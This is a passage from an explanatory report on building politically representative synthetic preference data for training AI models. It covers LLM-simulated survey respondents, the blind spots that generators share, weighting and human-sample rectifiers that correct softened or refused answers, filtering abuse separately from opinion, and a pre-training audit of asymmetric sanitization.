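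The researchers then asked what "this respondent" would think and replaced loaded terms with neutral ones. These changes brought Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini closer to real opinion on most questions, but moved Llama 3.1 70B slightly further away on average. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, as surveys do to put human respondents at ease, made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. The effects varied so much between questions that most may not carry over to new questions. The researchers compared whole populations, so their results don't show which party's simulated members became more accurate.

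The easiest way to improve candidate answers is to use Zhang and colleagues' instruction, which asks one model for four answers that represent different values. It raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer stressing economic or physical security from 30% to 53%. Many sets still lacked such answers, and an answer counted as traditional if it was more traditional than a balanced one, so a devout user might still find every answer too mild.

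### Why several generators can share a blind spot

Generators with different leans can offset one another's errors. Suppose real restrictionists average 4.6 on a five-point immigration scale, while one generator's simulated restrictionists average 4.0 and another's average 4.9. Taking a third of the data from the first generator and two-thirds from the second gives the correct average, but it mixes people who are too mild with people who are too extreme.

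If the generators instead average 3.4, 3.8 and 4.0, no mixture of them can average above 4.0, and adding a fourth generator with the same fault won't help. Shared faults are plausible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini mostly erred in the same direction when they simulated Europeans. PLURAL chooses randomly among three generators, which would preserve any tendency that all three share.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, studied the same problem with many personas on a single model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of 14 American surveys, they generated up to 300 varied personas and used the real answers to about 85% of the questions to calculate a weight for each persona. On the remaining questions, the weighted personas had an average squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for personas from the PERSONA dataset weighted the same way. The whole process cost about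 80 cents per survey.

On one survey, weighting every persona equally almost quadrupled the error. The method therefore depends on real answers as well as a varied set of personas. It reproduces a population's totals, not any individual's preferences.

Wang and colleagues also express the blind-spot problem mathematically. An ensemble can match a population only if some mixture of its members' answers matches it. Their Hong Kong results illustrate this. The error was generally larger on questions where Hong Kong and American opinion differed more, and the Gemini personas leaned toward the American answers. Personas written for Americans but weighted to match Hong Kong did better overall than personas written for Hong Kong, but the Hong Kong personas more often did better on the questions where opinion differed most.

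### Weighting what is missing

Builders can repair only the refusals that their pipeline records. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) had models predict how favourably voters viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, and excluded models that gave no usable percentages. It excluded Claude 3 Haiku from the analysis for Kamala Harris but not from the one for Donald Trump. Someone who saw only the usable answers would not notice this difference. Builders should therefore log each failed request with the persona, the topic, the political side and the reason for the failure.

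Weighting then gives more influence to the remaining answers from under-represented people. In a survey, the 100 conservatives from the earlier refusal example average 4.2, and the 40 with strong views answer 5. The table compares a generator that refuses to play 20 of the strong conservatives with one that plays them all but lowers 20 of the strong answers to 4.

| Illustrative figures | Refusals | Softening |
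|---|---|---|
| Strong conservatives in the data | 20 | 40 |
| Average before weighting | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weight for each strong conservative | 2 | 1 |
| Average after weighting | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Both faults lower the average to 4.0, but weighting fixes only the first. In the softened data, the number of strong conservatives is already correct, so their weight stays at 1 and their answers remain too mild.

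Weighting also corrects for refusals only under certain conditions. The weights have to follow strength of opinion, because counting every conservative 1.25 times would restore the group's size but leave its average at 4.0. The strong conservatives who remain must also resemble those the generator refused to play, and if it refuses all 40, none remain to weight. Weighting also reduces precision, making the 80 remaining answers about as informative as 71 equally weighted ones.

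### Correcting answers with a small human sample

Softened answers can be corrected only by comparison with real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a correction called a rectifier. A sample of people answer the questions themselves, and the generator answers as each of them. The average difference between the two sets of answers is then added to the average for all simulated people:

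corrected average = simulated average + (real average − simulated average among people with both answers)

The earlier reward-model example shows why each group needs its own correction. The generator lowered conservatives' rate of choosing the right-coded answer from 80% to 60% and raised liberals' rate from 20% to 24%. Separate corrections would add 20 points for conservatives and subtract 4 for liberals. A single correction based on equal numbers from both groups would add 8 points to each, leaving conservatives at 68% and moving liberals to 32%, further from their true rate of 20%.

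A rectifier corrects an average but leaves the individual rows unchanged, including any bland text in them. A builder could train the reward model to predict the corrected 80% rate instead of the original labels, but would still not know which choices the generator had flipped.

Builders can instead use human answers to fine-tune the generator. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a project that fine-tuned two models on about 2.9 million responses to social science experiments, which brought their prediction error 26% to 30% below GPT-4o's. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and rectification with a fixed number of human answers. *Beyond the Mean* treats the methods as complementary, so a builder might fine-tune on some of the answers and keep the rest for the correction.

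Some questions need more human answers than others to correct the generator's errors. If the generator is always half a point too mild, a few comparisons with human answers are enough to show it, but if its errors are erratic, many are needed. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes estimating how difficult each question is to correct before collecting any new answers. A poor estimate wastes some of the budget but does not bias the corrected result.

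### Filtering abuse without filtering opinions

Data that represents people faithfully will include views that a developer doesn't want an assistant to endorse, and some people express their views abusively. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the survey's values. If a respondent considered bribery justifiable or thought men had more right to a job than women, the generators wrote a case for that view. The researchers left later developers to decide how to use such rows. The models that Agarwal and colleagues trained barely changed on gender equality, possibly because the starting model's safety training worked against the new data.

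Builders can reduce the conflict by judging a text's position separately from its treatment of people. Proposals to stop nearly all immigration or to abolish the police are lawful political opinions, while calling immigrants vermin or urging readers to attack police officers is abuse. A filter should remove threats, dehumanising language and calls for violence, whatever the text's position. Shen and colleagues used a definition of harm that would mix the two judgements, because it includes encouraging "exclusion".

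When a text contains both an opinion and abuse, a model can rewrite it without the abuse. People who hold the opinion should then check that the rewrite states it as firmly as the original. Builders should also test the filter on left-wing and right-wing texts that human raters have matched for harshness. A log of every deleted row would then help them distinguish an unequal standard from a real difference in how often each side's texts are abusive.

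Some views are hard to classify. The belief that men have more right to a job than women is lawful to hold and common in some countries, but it also implies that women deserve fewer rights. Builders could keep it in data used to measure public opinion and exclude it from data used to reward an assistant, provided they document the exclusion.

### Learning from real users' choices

Builders can also infer personas from choices that users have already made. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model guesses which of two answers a user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanations behind wrong guesses and, from the rest, keeps the set that best predicts the user's other choices. The model writes a persona from that set, and the method adds a few of the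 user's most informative past choices as examples.

The researchers tested the method on users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and on PRISM participants. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The gain came from the examples, which gave 62.0% and 57.8% without a persona. Personas without examples did slightly worse than no personalisation, though the smaller Llama 3.1 8B benefited from personas. This is a reason for builders worried about sanitization to keep the original choices, since a model's summary of a user can lose opinions that the choices contain.

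The method needs no training and works with as few as five comparisons per user, but users can only choose among the answers they see. To find contested cases for the benchmark, Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. This would have excluded any pair in which all five rejected the answer a conservative user chose, and such pairs are the best evidence of a shared blind spot.

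Two large public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, now record participants' political views. Community Alignment, collected by Zhang and colleagues, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which would let a builder compare how people with different politics judge the same answers. However, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers, so views that it softens may be missing.

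*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, which covers 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and records their party. Participants compared whole conversations with two models. A model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups and 1.5 between political groups. Because participants chose their own topics, the parties could still differ much more in their preferences about abortion or policing. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed part of a later release. That part contains 3,740 votes from Democrats and 2,998 from Republicans, which leaves little data on any single political issue.

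### An audit before training

An audit before training shows which of these repairs a dataset needs. The audit starts with matched items, and the biographies by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues are a good model. Two biographies can be identical except for the word "liberal" or "conservative", and the basic survey questions avoid partisan terms. The builder should add strong and unpopular positions from both sides, matched by how much support they have.

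The audit also needs real people from each side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) recruited a sample that was 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal, and analyzed participants by their positions on each issue instead of their general label, so a conservative who supports legal abortion counts as a supporter on that issue. The generator should simulate these same people so that the builder can compare the simulated people with the real ones at each stage.

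| Stage | Comparison | Sign of asymmetric sanitization |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Generated profiles and real people's accounts of themselves | Strong views disappear more often from one side |
| Candidate answers | Each answer and the view a person wanted to see | One side more often finds no answer that expresses its view |
| Choices | Each person's choice and their simulated counterpart's | One side's counterparts choose milder answers or refuse more often |
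| Filtering | Rows before and after the filter | One side loses more rows at equal harshness |

The report should give each side's refusals on the first attempt, its average signed error, and the average absolute error. The last figure matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the signed average. In Chapala and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B chose the approved answer too often on racial diversity and too rarely on gay marriage. These errors partly cancelled, so the average signed error was 0.12, while the average absolute error was 0.18.

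With 200 people on each side and 20 pairs per person, the choice comparison would take 8,000 human judgements. At the $1.30 each that Banerjee and colleagues report, this would cost about $10,400. On the same assumptions as the larger experiment proposed earlier, the audit would measure, to within about 2 percentage points, how often each side chooses its own answers. The builder should leave some participants' judgements out of any later correction and use them to test it, because a correction will look accurate on the judgements used to produce it.
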